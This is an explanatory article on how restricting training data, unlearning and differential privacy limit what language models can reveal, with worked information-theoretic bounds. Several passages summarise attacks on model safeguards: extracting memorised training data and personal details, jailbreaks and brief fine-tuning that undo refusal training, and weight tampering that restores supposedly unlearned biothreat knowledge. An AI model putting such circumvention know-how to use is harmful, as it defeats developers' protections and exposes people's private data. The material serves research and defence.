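# Restricting training data to limit what a deployed AI model can reveal

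## Where a deployed model's information comes from

Dataset restriction means limiting what an AI model can reveal by controlling the data its developers train it on. It relies on the fact that a model cannot recall what it never learned, however anyone phrases the question. Developers restrict data either to keep particular records or secrets from leaking or to keep a hazardous field of knowledge, such as the biology of pathogens that could serve as weapons, out of a model. How well this works depends on how a language model stores information from its training data and on where else its answers can come from.

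### Tokens, weights and training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It generates text by picking a likely next token, adding it to the sequence and repeating. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and a large model has billions of them.

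Training sets the weights. For a text made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, give the quantity that training tries to make small:

L(θ) = −log ∏ f_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and the product runs over all the tokens in the text. The loss L falls whenever the model gives the real text a higher probability. A model can raise that probability by learning grammar, learning facts about the world or storing the sentence itself, and the loss doesn't depend on which it uses. Carlini and colleagues note that, by the formula alone, the best solution would be to memorise what follows every passage in the training set.

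The weights are too small to hold most of the training text word for word. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes. To measure how much a model can store, they trained small GPT-type models on random strings of bits, which have no pattern to learn, so whatever a model can predict about them it must have stored. The models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly a two-thousandth of its training text. The rate varies with the setting. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar test that used random labels and a different family of small models.

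Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, a long training run on a huge corpus taken mainly from the web. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on much less text, chosen for purposes such as teaching it to follow instructions or decline certain requests. Dataset restriction mostly applies to pretraining, although secrets in the fine-tuning data can leak too.

### Memorising a text and learning a fact

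If a model prints a sentence from its training data, this doesn't quite prove that it memorised the sentence. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that later prints the right digits may have stored the line, or it may be able to do the multiplication. They therefore define unintended memorisation as

mem = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

where H measures uncertainty in bits, X is the dataset, Θ is the process that generates text of this kind and Θ̂ is the trained model. In plain words, it is the number of bits that the trained model saves in describing the data, over and above what good general knowledge of the language would already save. In practice a larger model with much wider training stands in for Θ when the data are real text.

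Models do copy some training text verbatim, though. Carlini and colleagues picked out 1,800 suspicious passages from the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and confirmed that 604 of them came from its training data. One gave a person's name, address, email, phone number and fax number. The researchers stress that a model can reproduce a string found in just one training document, but this doesn't mean the model saw the string only once. For each random-looking string they list, the one document containing it repeated it between 10 and 311 times, and OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the whole corpus about 12 times.

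Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, provided stronger evidence for this by controlling how often texts were repeated. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into a web corpus between 0 and 256 times each, then trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. At the same number of copies, memorisation was weaker with the larger corpus and stronger with the larger model. Some test questions left a measurable trace after a single insertion. In 1-billion-parameter models, texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training were no longer memorised at the end. Memorisation therefore depends on how often a record occurs relative to the rest of the training data, and how recently the model was trained on it.

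*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested models on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from ordinary web data. Given the text that preceded each one in the original document, a 6.9-billion-parameter model completed 13.6% of them exactly, and a 160-million-parameter model completed 2.7%. These figures may somewhat overstate memorization because a prompt can contain cues, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports from earlier work. For example, if a person's name comes just before an email address built from that name, a model might guess the address without having memorized it.

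Learning a fact, unlike memorizing a passage, doesn't depend on any particular string. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases recovered the details more often than the one trained on exact copies, at least when the number of repetitions was high. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) finds that quantity also matters in real corpora, where a model's accuracy on a factual question rises with the number of pretraining documents that mention the people or things in it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a middle case called "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a passage together from several near-copies. A developer who deletes only exact matches will miss both the near-copies and the paraphrases.

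### Tracing one answer

Dora Sloan, a competitive diver from Phoenix, Arizona, is one of the invented people in the *Hubble* biographies. Suppose someone asks a deployed model which university she attended, and it answers correctly. The answer may come from the model's weights, because her biography was in the training data. This is called parametric knowledge. It may come from the prompt, if the user pasted in her CV, or from a search tool that fetches a web page and adds its text to the model's input. Or the model may have inferred it, for example by combining a college diving roster it learned in training with a home town the user mentioned.

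Dataset restriction changes only what is in the weights. It can hinder reasoning by removing some premises, but a model may still reach the conclusion from facts that nobody thought to remove. Wei and colleagues found a modest example of this indirect leakage. They inserted chat logs under random usernames into training data, then asked the model which of ten usernames matched a described personality. In the best case, for chats it had seen 64 times, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

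Restricting training data doesn't limit what a model can read in its prompt or through a search tool. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 1,000 new multiple-choice questions to models trained on a web corpus without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models scored close to chance on the questions alone, but did nearly as well as a model trained on unfiltered data when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. The model seems to add little when a page simply states the answer, because a person with the same search tool could have found the page without it. That argument is less convincing when the hard part is understanding the page or combining it with others.

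### A single record and a whole field

Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 the usernames of six people in an online chat, which appeared in exactly one training document. If the developer had left out that document, the model could have produced the names only by luck. To protect a record like this, it makes sense to find and remove the record and its copies, or to put a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the model. What counts as one record can still be unclear, since a person's contact details may appear on several pages.

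Knowledge of a hazardous field, unlike a single fact, is spread across many documents. The WMDP-Bio benchmark uses multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself as a proxy for knowledge useful in making a biological weapon, and it comes with a collection of 24,453 papers on such subjects. Deleting any one of these papers would probably change very little, because others cover the same ground. For the same reason, limiting the influence of each record would not stop a model from learning the field. A bigger corpus helps with a lone phone number, but it would not help here in the same way if the extra text included more papers on the field. The developer has to find nearly all the relevant documents and decide which subjects belong to the field.

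In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for methods that remove knowledge after training. They consider these methods most workable for removing identifiable data points. Capabilities are harder to remove because they are spread through the model and can arise from combinations of harmless knowledge.

Both aims concern what a model knows, and restricting data seems to have less effect on how it behaves. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to attack than unfiltered ones. They speculate that precise scientific knowledge depends on a small subset of documents, whereas a model can show a tendency such as toxicity without precise knowledge.

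### Absence and refusal

The more common way to stop a model from revealing something is to fine-tune it to refuse, but the model still has the knowledge. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around the refusal training, can bring it out, and so can a little more training. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as 10 examples was enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. EleutherAI, the research group behind the filtered models, writes in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help with one even if it never refuses.

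Unlearning is meant to provide the benefits of leaving knowledge out of the training data without retraining from scratch. The developer trains a finished model further to remove chosen knowledge. This appears to work on ordinary tests. When Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, its score on WMDP-Bio fell from 70% to between 24% and 32%, where guessing gives 25%. They then attacked the resulting models by altering their weights or internal activity. Under the most effective attack, seven of the eight scored between 57% and 71%. The eighth scored 36%, but it could hardly write fluent text anymore. Undoing the leading methods took no more than 16 steps of fine-tuning.

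*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a case in which Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject, and most of the hazardous capability came back. Ten unrelated examples can't teach virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and the fine-tuning removed whatever was blocking it. Some other attacks did use biology papers, so they may have taught the model the biology again.

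*SoK* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that current unlearning methods suppress knowledge more than they erase it. Other accounts mostly agree. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn to suppress the display of knowledge while the knowledge remains. Barez and colleagues report that one popular method gets much of its effect by injecting noise when the model detects a forbidden topic. This makes sense because unlearning rewards a model for no longer showing the knowledge, and blocking the output is an easier way to do that than removing the knowledge.

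Leaving material out of a model's training data doesn't fully protect it, since an attacker can teach the model what was left out. But the attacker needs the material itself, and much more of it than if the model had already learned it. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text.

### Open and closed deployment

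How much this difference matters depends on who holds the weights. In a closed deployment, the developer keeps them on its own servers and can screen prompts and answers, watch for misuse, ban accounts or replace the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them privately without the developer's screening, and train the model to stop refusing requests. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, as the University of Oxford noted when it announced the *Deep Ignorance* study. For such a model, the knowledge missing from the weights may be the only serious obstacle to misuse that the developer can leave in place.

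Restricting training data can also benefit closed models. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that researchers recovered over ten thousand training examples from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries and no access to the weights. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models, and thieves could leak the weights.

In a closed deployment, a filtered model's ability to use information in the prompt can even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep sensitive material in a separate database and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users. A vetted biologist would then get help with dual-use questions, while other users would get a model without that information.

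## What a restricted dataset can prove

If testers fail to get a secret out of a model, someone else may still find a prompt that works. Information theory can provide a limit on what the model reveals that holds for every prompt, but only under certain conditions. This limit is very tight for a random password but nearly useless for a scientific fact.

### Mutual information

Let S be a secret, treated as random because the attacker doesn't know its value. Its entropy, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), measures the attacker's uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a key chosen at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities has 128 bits. H(S | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after the attacker sees something else, Y, such as a model's output. The mutual information between S and Y is the difference:

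I(S; Y) = H(S) − H(S | Y)

For example, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies, drawing each person's university at random from a list of 300. The university therefore has log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits of entropy. A page that names the university has about 8.2 bits of mutual information with it, and a page that only narrows the list to 150 has 1 bit. If Y is independent of S, their mutual information is zero, and seeing Y doesn't change the probability of any value of S.

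### From the dataset to the answer

A secret S affects the dataset D, training turns D into the weights W, and the model uses W to produce the output Y. Information about S can be lost at each stage but can't increase, a result known as the data-processing inequality.

To derive it, split the mutual information between S and the pair (D, W) in two ways:

I(S; D) + I(S; W | D) = I(S; W) + I(S; D | W)

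The term I(S; W | D) is what the weights would tell about the secret to someone who already had the dataset. It is zero if training used nothing else connected with S, because the other ingredients, such as the random starting weights, have nothing to do with it. The last term can't be negative. So I(S; W) is at most I(S; D). The same argument works for the step from weights to output, provided that the prompt brings in nothing about the secret, and the result is

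I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; W) ≤ I(S; D)

The inequality holds for any processing, random or not, so it doesn't depend on the model's size or training method. If an attacker sends thousands of prompts and bases each one on earlier answers, Y stands for the whole conversation. The middle term covers an attacker who downloads the weights and examines them directly.

### A random key

Suppose a company generates a 128-bit encryption key at random and keeps it on a device that has no contact with the training data. Then the training data D contains no information about the key S, so the model's output Y contains none either (I(S; D) = I(S; Y) = 0). *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) uses an attacker's highest probability of guessing a secret in one try, before and after seeing the output. For this key, the probability is 2⁻¹²⁸ both times. A model asked for the key may well print 128 bits, but they will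 almost certainly be wrong. Even an attacker who could check a trillion different guesses a second for 14 billion years would have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the key.

This requires that nothing in the pipeline depends on S. D therefore has to include the pretraining corpus, the fine-tuning examples, the feedback from human raters and any text written by another model that had seen the key. Even a filter can leak information. If a developer deletes the staff pages of everyone who works on a secret project and leaves the other staff pages in, the gaps in the staff list show who works on it.

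The prompt must reveal nothing about S even to someone who knows the model's weights, which is stricter than requiring that it reveal nothing on its own. Suppose a company disguises its key by combining it with a random string of the same length, and the random string ends up in the training data. The disguised key and the random string each look like random bits, so neither reveals the key alone. But if a user pastes the disguised key into a prompt, the model may be able to combine the two and print the real key. A search tool that can find the key breaks the guarantee more directly.

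Most personal facts, unlike random keys, are related to other facts. If a developer leaves out a person's university from Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a model can do no better than a 1 in 300 guess, because the researchers chose the university independently of everything else. A real diver's university is related to her home town, her sport and her teammates. If the dataset mentions these, I(S; D) is above zero even though no document names the university.

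A small value above zero can be misleading because mutual information is an average. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) repeats Smith's example of a system that reveals the whole secret one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. For a 128-bit key, its mutual information is 16 bits, the same as for a system that always reveals only the first 16 bits of the key. But an attacker can guess the key with a probability of about 1/8 in the first system and only 2⁻¹¹² in the second.

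Smith therefore proposed min-entropy leakage, the logarithm of the factor by which the output raises the chance of a correct guess. By this measure, the occasional complete leak is about 125 bits and the steady partial leak is 16. A developer who can show only that I(S; D) is small hasn't ruled out an occasional complete leak, but if I(S; D) is exactly zero, no output can help the attacker.

### Facts that follow from the data

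Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies also give each person a working city, which is always where their employer is headquartered. Suppose a developer deletes every sentence that gives a working city but leaves in the employers and a list of company headquarters. No document now states where anyone works, but a reader can look up a person's employer and then the employer's headquarters. So H(S | D) = 0, and I(S; D) = H(S), its maximum. The data-processing inequality still holds, but it no longer rules out the model revealing every working city.

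Many scientific facts are like the working city. If a result follows from published measurements and known laws, an ideal reasoner with the data has no uncertainty about it, even if no paper states it. The limit is even less informative in mathematics, because a theorem follows from the axioms and so has zero entropy even without any data. I(S; Y) is therefore 0 whether or not the model prints a proof.

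This happens because ordinary information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. A real observer's computing power is limited, so a secret can be safe even if the data fully determine it. For example, an RSA public key, which its owner publishes so others can send them encrypted messages, determines the matching private key. If the public key is in the training data, the inequality doesn't guarantee that the private key stays secret. But if the keys are long enough, nobody knows how to compute the private key from the public one in a feasible amount of time.

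Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. Let V be the set of prediction methods that the observer can use. Each method f takes the data and gives a probability for every possible value of the secret. The uncertainty that remains is the loss of the best method in the set:

H_V(S | D) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[D](S)]

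The usable information is how much the data reduce this loss, compared with the best prediction made without them:

I_V(D → S) = H_V(S | ∅) − H_V(S | D)

If V contains every possible method, usable information is the same as mutual information. If V is smaller, computation can increase usable information. For example, encrypted text has almost no usable information for a program that only processes ordinary language, but decrypting the text adds a lot. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, arguing that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The mathematics is the same under either description because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, not usable information.

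Xu and colleagues prove that if the data are independent of the secret, the usable information is zero for every V. The guarantee for the random key therefore still holds. They also prove that adding methods to V can never increase the uncertainty about the secret that remains given the data. So a more capable model may be able to work out a fact that another model trained on the same filtered dataset can't.

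For a scientific field, filtering mostly makes knowledge harder to reconstruct. If a developer deletes a review article that explains a method but the remaining papers still imply the method, the mutual information doesn't change. The usable information may fall a lot, though, because a model has to find the relevant papers and put the argument together itself.

### How much computation it takes

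Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put a limit on computing time into the definition of information. For some data X, they consider all programs P that can run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to the data. They choose the program that gives the shortest total description, counting the length of the program and the bits needed to specify the data with its help:

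P* = arg min { |P| + E[log 1/P(X)] }

The length of P* is the epiplexity, the amount of structure an observer with that much time can learn. The other term, time-bounded entropy, is the part that still looks random to that observer.

AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself. It used no human games, and a short program can contain both the rules of chess and the learning method. By the usual measures of information, it therefore gained almost none, but its weights hold megabytes of knowledge about openings and tactics. Removing every chess book from a dataset would not have kept that knowledge out of AlphaZero, because it got the knowledge from computation.

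Finzi and colleagues also tested how hard it is to learn the results of simple computations. They took rows of 64 cells, each either on or off, and updated each row 48 times by a fixed rule that sets a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The first row always determines the last, so an ideal observer could predict it with certainty. The models quickly learned to predict the result of one rule, made no progress on another, and kept improving on a third as they got more training compute.

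The direction of prediction can also matter. In a shorter version of the task that used the hardest of these rules, models learned to predict the later row from the earlier one about as well as is theoretically possible, but did worse at predicting the earlier row from the later one. So a dataset may contain the consequences of a secret without making the secret easy to recover.

Knowledge about pathogens is probably harder to infer than the working city, which takes one lookup, and easier than the private key, which nobody can compute, but no theorem establishes exactly how hard it is. Finzi and colleagues expect that a model with more compute will usually extract more structure from the same data, and that less of the data will appear random to it, though they describe an exception. They measured what particular neural networks learned, and a better method might learn more. Xu and colleagues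 can estimate usable information with statistical guarantees, but they need many samples of data paired with answers. Their estimate also applies only to the set V chosen in advance, and an attacker can use a method outside that set.

The computation can also happen after training. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), which discusses epiplexity in physics, points out that running a simulation turns implicit structure into a form that a limited observer can use. A deployed model that can write and run code could do the same with knowledge that its training data only implied. How often models infer missing facts has to be measured.

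### How much fits in the weights

Another possible limit is how much a model can store. A model's weights can't hold more bits of information about the training data than the weights themselves take up. Morris and colleagues prove a version of this for individual examples. If the examples are independent, the sum of what a model memorises about each one can't exceed the entropy of its weights.

Models seem to store much less than the size of their files would allow. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter by training models on random biographical facts and calculating the fewest bits that could account for their accuracy. Reaching that capacity took about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, and with 100 exposures the capacity was 1 bit per parameter. Reducing the weights to 8 bits each did not change the capacity, but reducing them to 4 bits lowered it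 to 0.7 bits per parameter. They estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

Morris and colleagues estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter using models with at most 20 million parameters. When they doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. They call their figures a lower bound because training may not find the weights that store the most. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits, but the estimate of 0.8 bits in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* is below that range.

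In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies trained their models too briefly and didn't tune them enough, so language models may hold substantially more information than those studies found. They trained very small one-layer networks on random facts, such as a capital city for each country, and showed them each fact up to 40,000 times. For 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, they looked for the narrowest network that could learn every fact. A network's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

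This result doesn't show that a whole model can exceed the linear estimates by a large factor, because it leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate list of numbers for every entity and relation. In these experiments, the table grew with the number of facts. The number of other parameters grew only with the square of a logarithm, which at a fixed precision is too slow to hold ever more random facts, so much of the storage must be in the table.

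Whether a model can store 3.6 or 0.8 bits per parameter hardly matters to a developer who wants to keep one document secret. At 3.6 bits, a model with a billion parameters can hold about 450 megabytes. A 60-kilobyte document, roughly the length of a long article, would take up about 0.013% of that, or 0.06% of the model's capacity at 0.8 bits. Even at the higher rate, the developer would have to shrink the model to about 133,000 parameters to make it too small to hold the document, and it would be useless long before then. A 128-bit key would need the capacity of only about 36 parameters at that rate.

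A model may also have room for the knowledge of a whole field. If each of the 24,453 papers in the WMDP-Bio collection were 60 kilobytes long, their text would take up about 1.5 gigabytes, and the knowledge in them would take up less. By the same estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold 3.6 gigabytes.

A limit on the total amount a model can store also doesn't determine which documents it stores. On average, a huge corpus does seem to make a model less likely to store any particular document. Morris and colleagues trained models on web text with duplicates removed. When the dataset was large enough, the models could complete passages from it about as often as passages they had never seen. But a large dataset doesn't protect a document that appears in it many times, or one that the model is more likely to store for another reason.

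Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on useful biographies mixed with junk text, using seven junk tokens for every useful one. When a model saw each useful fact 100 times, the junk reduced its capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, the reduction was only 1.3-fold. When the researchers put a special token in front of every useful biography, much as a website's name might appear at the start of its pages, the reduction at 100 exposures fell from 20-fold to twofold. The models learned to favor the marked text without being told that it was useful. So a model might still retain a sensitive document from a source full of useful facts, even when most of the corpus is junk.

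A model sometimes has to store details of rare examples to be accurate. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) studied a simple problem in which an algorithm sees n examples of a group, each described by d numbers, and must decide whether a new example belongs to it. They set the difficulty so that one example was just enough to learn from. For groups that follow a bell-shaped distribution, they proved that any reasonably accurate algorithm must store on the order of d/n bits about its examples, beyond what it learns about the group itself. With a single example, this is about d bits, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the amount falls as the number of examples grows.

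Feldman and colleagues suggest that language models face many problems of this kind, because many subjects come up only a few times in ordinary text. The proof is about an idealised task, so it doesn't show that a language model will store any particular phone number. But the proof does make it risky to assume that a good model will discard rare records because they don't seem useful, unless the training method limits each record's effect, as differential privacy does.

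## Guarantees about single records

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can change the finished model. This guarantee holds even when the secret is in the training data, whereas the information-theoretic bound only helps if the data contain no information about the secret.

### The definition

Let M be a training procedure that uses some randomness, so that the same dataset can lead to different models. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains a record the other lacks. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes E,

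Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

An outcome can be anything about the finished model, for example, that it prints Dora Sloan's phone number when asked. The probability of that outcome with her record in the training data is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a small probability δ. The bound also holds with D and D′ swapped, so adding the record can't make an outcome much less likely either.

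*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) states that anything someone does with the output of a differentially private procedure is also differentially private, whatever else they know. The guarantee therefore holds for any number of prompts of any kind, and for an attacker who downloads the weights. It also limits membership inference, where someone tries to tell from a model whether a particular record was in its training data.

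With ε = 2, the factor is e² ≈ 7.4. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 300 chance of guessing a person's university when that person's record is not in the training data. Including the record can raise the chance to at most about 2.5%. The guarantee is much weaker for a yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone has a certain illness. If the attacker would be wrong half the time without the record, including it could cut the error rate to as little as 6.8%, making the attacker right about 93% of the time. These are worst cases, and a real model may leak far less.

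### Private gradient descent

In ordinary training, the developer takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how to change the weights to reduce the loss on that example. The developer averages the gradients, moves the weights a small step and repeats with another batch. A single unusual example can have a very large gradient and change the weights a lot.

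The private version, DP-SGD, replaces the average with

g = (1/B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

where B is the batch size, gᵢ is the gradient of example i and ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. The part with the minimum is called clipping. It shortens any gradient longer than C to length C, so no example can move the sum by more than C. The noise is a random number for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σC. It can hide what one example contributes, but whatever thousands of examples have in common adds up and stands out from the noise.

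Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so the developer also has to track the total privacy loss. Adding up the ε of each step gives a valid upper bound, but usually one that is far too high. Better methods track how the possible losses combine and account for each example being in only a few randomly chosen batches.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters using differential privacy. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The dataset had 13 trillion tokens, so a given sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch. This is why fairly little noise (σ ≈ 0.61) was enough for a total ε of 2.0, with δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The large batches also helped the model learn, because the same noise matters less in a sum over more examples.

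### What VaultGemma remembers and what it lost

Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training data and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They counted exact matches and continuations that differed by up to 10%. VaultGemma produced neither, while every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised a detectable amount. Google had trained VaultGemma on the same mixture of data as Gemma 2, using a similar recipe, so the private training is the likely reason for the difference. The test covers only one way of prompting, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on the test.

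VaultGemma is much less useful than ordinary models of its size. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B and 6.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the three models scored 51.8%, 71.3% and 51.1% respectively. Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Gemma 3's newer data and training methods may explain some of the gap between it and VaultGemma.

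Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, studied what a privately trained model does when it hasn't learned something. They gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles, asked them to write the articles and used another model to check each claim against the real text. For science articles written after 2020, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though its training data could not have included these articles and Google's probably did. VaultGemma made things up where it had failed to learn the facts, instead of leaving them out. Human annotators often disagreed with the automatic checker, but they also found more unsupported claims from a privately trained model.

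When Google released VaultGemma, it was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start, according to Sinha and colleagues. Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example of private pretraining in 2026. Applying differential privacy only to fine-tuning takes less compute. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this for a model that completes programmers' code. This method protects the fine-tuning data, but the model may already have memorised secrets during pretraining.

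Private fine-tuning can also keep a model from learning what it was fine-tuned to learn. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles that included new ones about AI. Fine-tuning without privacy raised the share of correct claims about those topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. With ε = 8, the share was 31.6%, so the model seemed to have learned nothing useful about them.

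### Facts that appear in many records

VaultGemma's guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a document or a person. The training pipeline could split a long document across several sequences. It could also sample the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate record.

To see what happens to a fact in k sequences, remove the sequences one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^ε, plus δ, so after k removals

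Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

where D′ now lacks all k sequences. With ε = 2, the factor is about 55 for two sequences and 403 for three. For the university that an attacker could guess with a 1 in 300 chance, three sequences are therefore enough to make the limit higher than 100%, which is no limit at all.

A random 128-bit key is better protected because it is almost impossible to guess without the data. If it appears in one training sequence, an attacker's chance of getting it from VaultGemma is at most about 1 in 9 billion, and nearly all of that comes from δ. If it appears in seven sequences, the limit rises to about 1 in 48,000, and with thirteen it exceeds 100%. A more detailed analysis of the training run might give somewhat better limits, but each additional copy would still weaken them.

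For a fact in 50 sequences, the exponent is 100 and the factor is about 3 × 10⁴³. A factor that large provides no meaningful protection, and a well-known laboratory technique may appear in far more than 50 sequences. Differential privacy can therefore protect a person's record, but it can't guarantee that a widely described technique stays out of a model. A developer could try to treat a whole hazardous field as one record, but the noise would then have to hide the combined effect of thousands of papers, and leaving them out would be simpler.

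A model may still fail to learn a fact that the guarantee doesn't cover. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on made-up facts about the capitals of fictional places, repeating each one up to 60 times in every pass through the data, for 15 passes. When ε was 13 or lower, the model learned none of them. The experiment was small, with only five facts at each level of repetition, and a large training run can reach the same ε with much less noise relative to the batch. VaultGemma learned enough to answer 11% of the TriviaQA questions, presumably from facts that appeared in many sequences. So a developer can't rely on private training either to prevent a model from learning repeated facts or to let it learn them.

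### Copying from ordinary models

Models trained without such guarantees can reproduce very long texts. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. Most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, but one model reproduced at least 94% of each of four books, two of them still in copyright. They did not need to jailbreak two of the models, despite the companies' safeguards.

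A small percentage of a book can still be a lot of text. The 4% that the researchers recovered from one novel was about 3,200 words. They mostly chose books that earlier work had found to be heavily memorised by another model, so the results don't show how much of an average book a model can reproduce. They also used different settings for each model, and warn against using the results to rank the models.

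*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that researchers should distinguish memorisation from good prediction by comparing the probability a model gives a passage with the probability it gives similar text from outside the training data. Good prediction is unlikely to explain the extraction of a whole novel, though. Ahmed and colleagues also tried to extract a novel published after the models' training data ended, and failed with all four models.

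Prompts alone may not bring out everything a model has memorised. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a model on new data can bring out text it memorised in earlier training, and describes it as very plausible that fine-tuning leading models would reveal much more.

### Near access-freeness

Copyright protects the way a work expresses its ideas but not the ideas themselves, so a developer who only wants to prevent copying may not need differential privacy. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a weaker condition called near access-freeness. It compares a model's answers with those of a "safe" model that had no access to the protected work. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every answer y and every protected work C,

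p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x)

The same limit applies to the total probability of all answers that closely resemble the work. If k is 10 and the safe model would produce such an answer by accident with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, the real model would produce one with probability at most 2⁻¹⁹⁰.

Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive, so Vyas and colleagues get by with two. They assume that each protected work appears in only one training example. They split the dataset in half and train one model on each half, q₁ and q₂, so at least one of the two has never seen any given work. The combined model gives each answer the lower of the two probabilities, then rescales them to add up to 1:

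p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x)

Suppose each model recites a book from its own half of the data 50% of the time, and otherwise writes the same kind of ordinary text as the other. Since q₂ was not trained on q₁'s book, it gives that text a probability of practically zero, and so the minimum of the two models' probabilities is practically zero too. The same is true of q₂'s book. Only the ordinary text is left, so the combined model almost never recites either book.

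The guarantee is stronger the more the two models agree. Vyas and colleagues prove that k is at most −log₂(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two models' answers. TV is 0 if the answers are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In the example, TV is 1/2, so k is at most 1, and the combined model is at most twice as likely to copy as the safe one.

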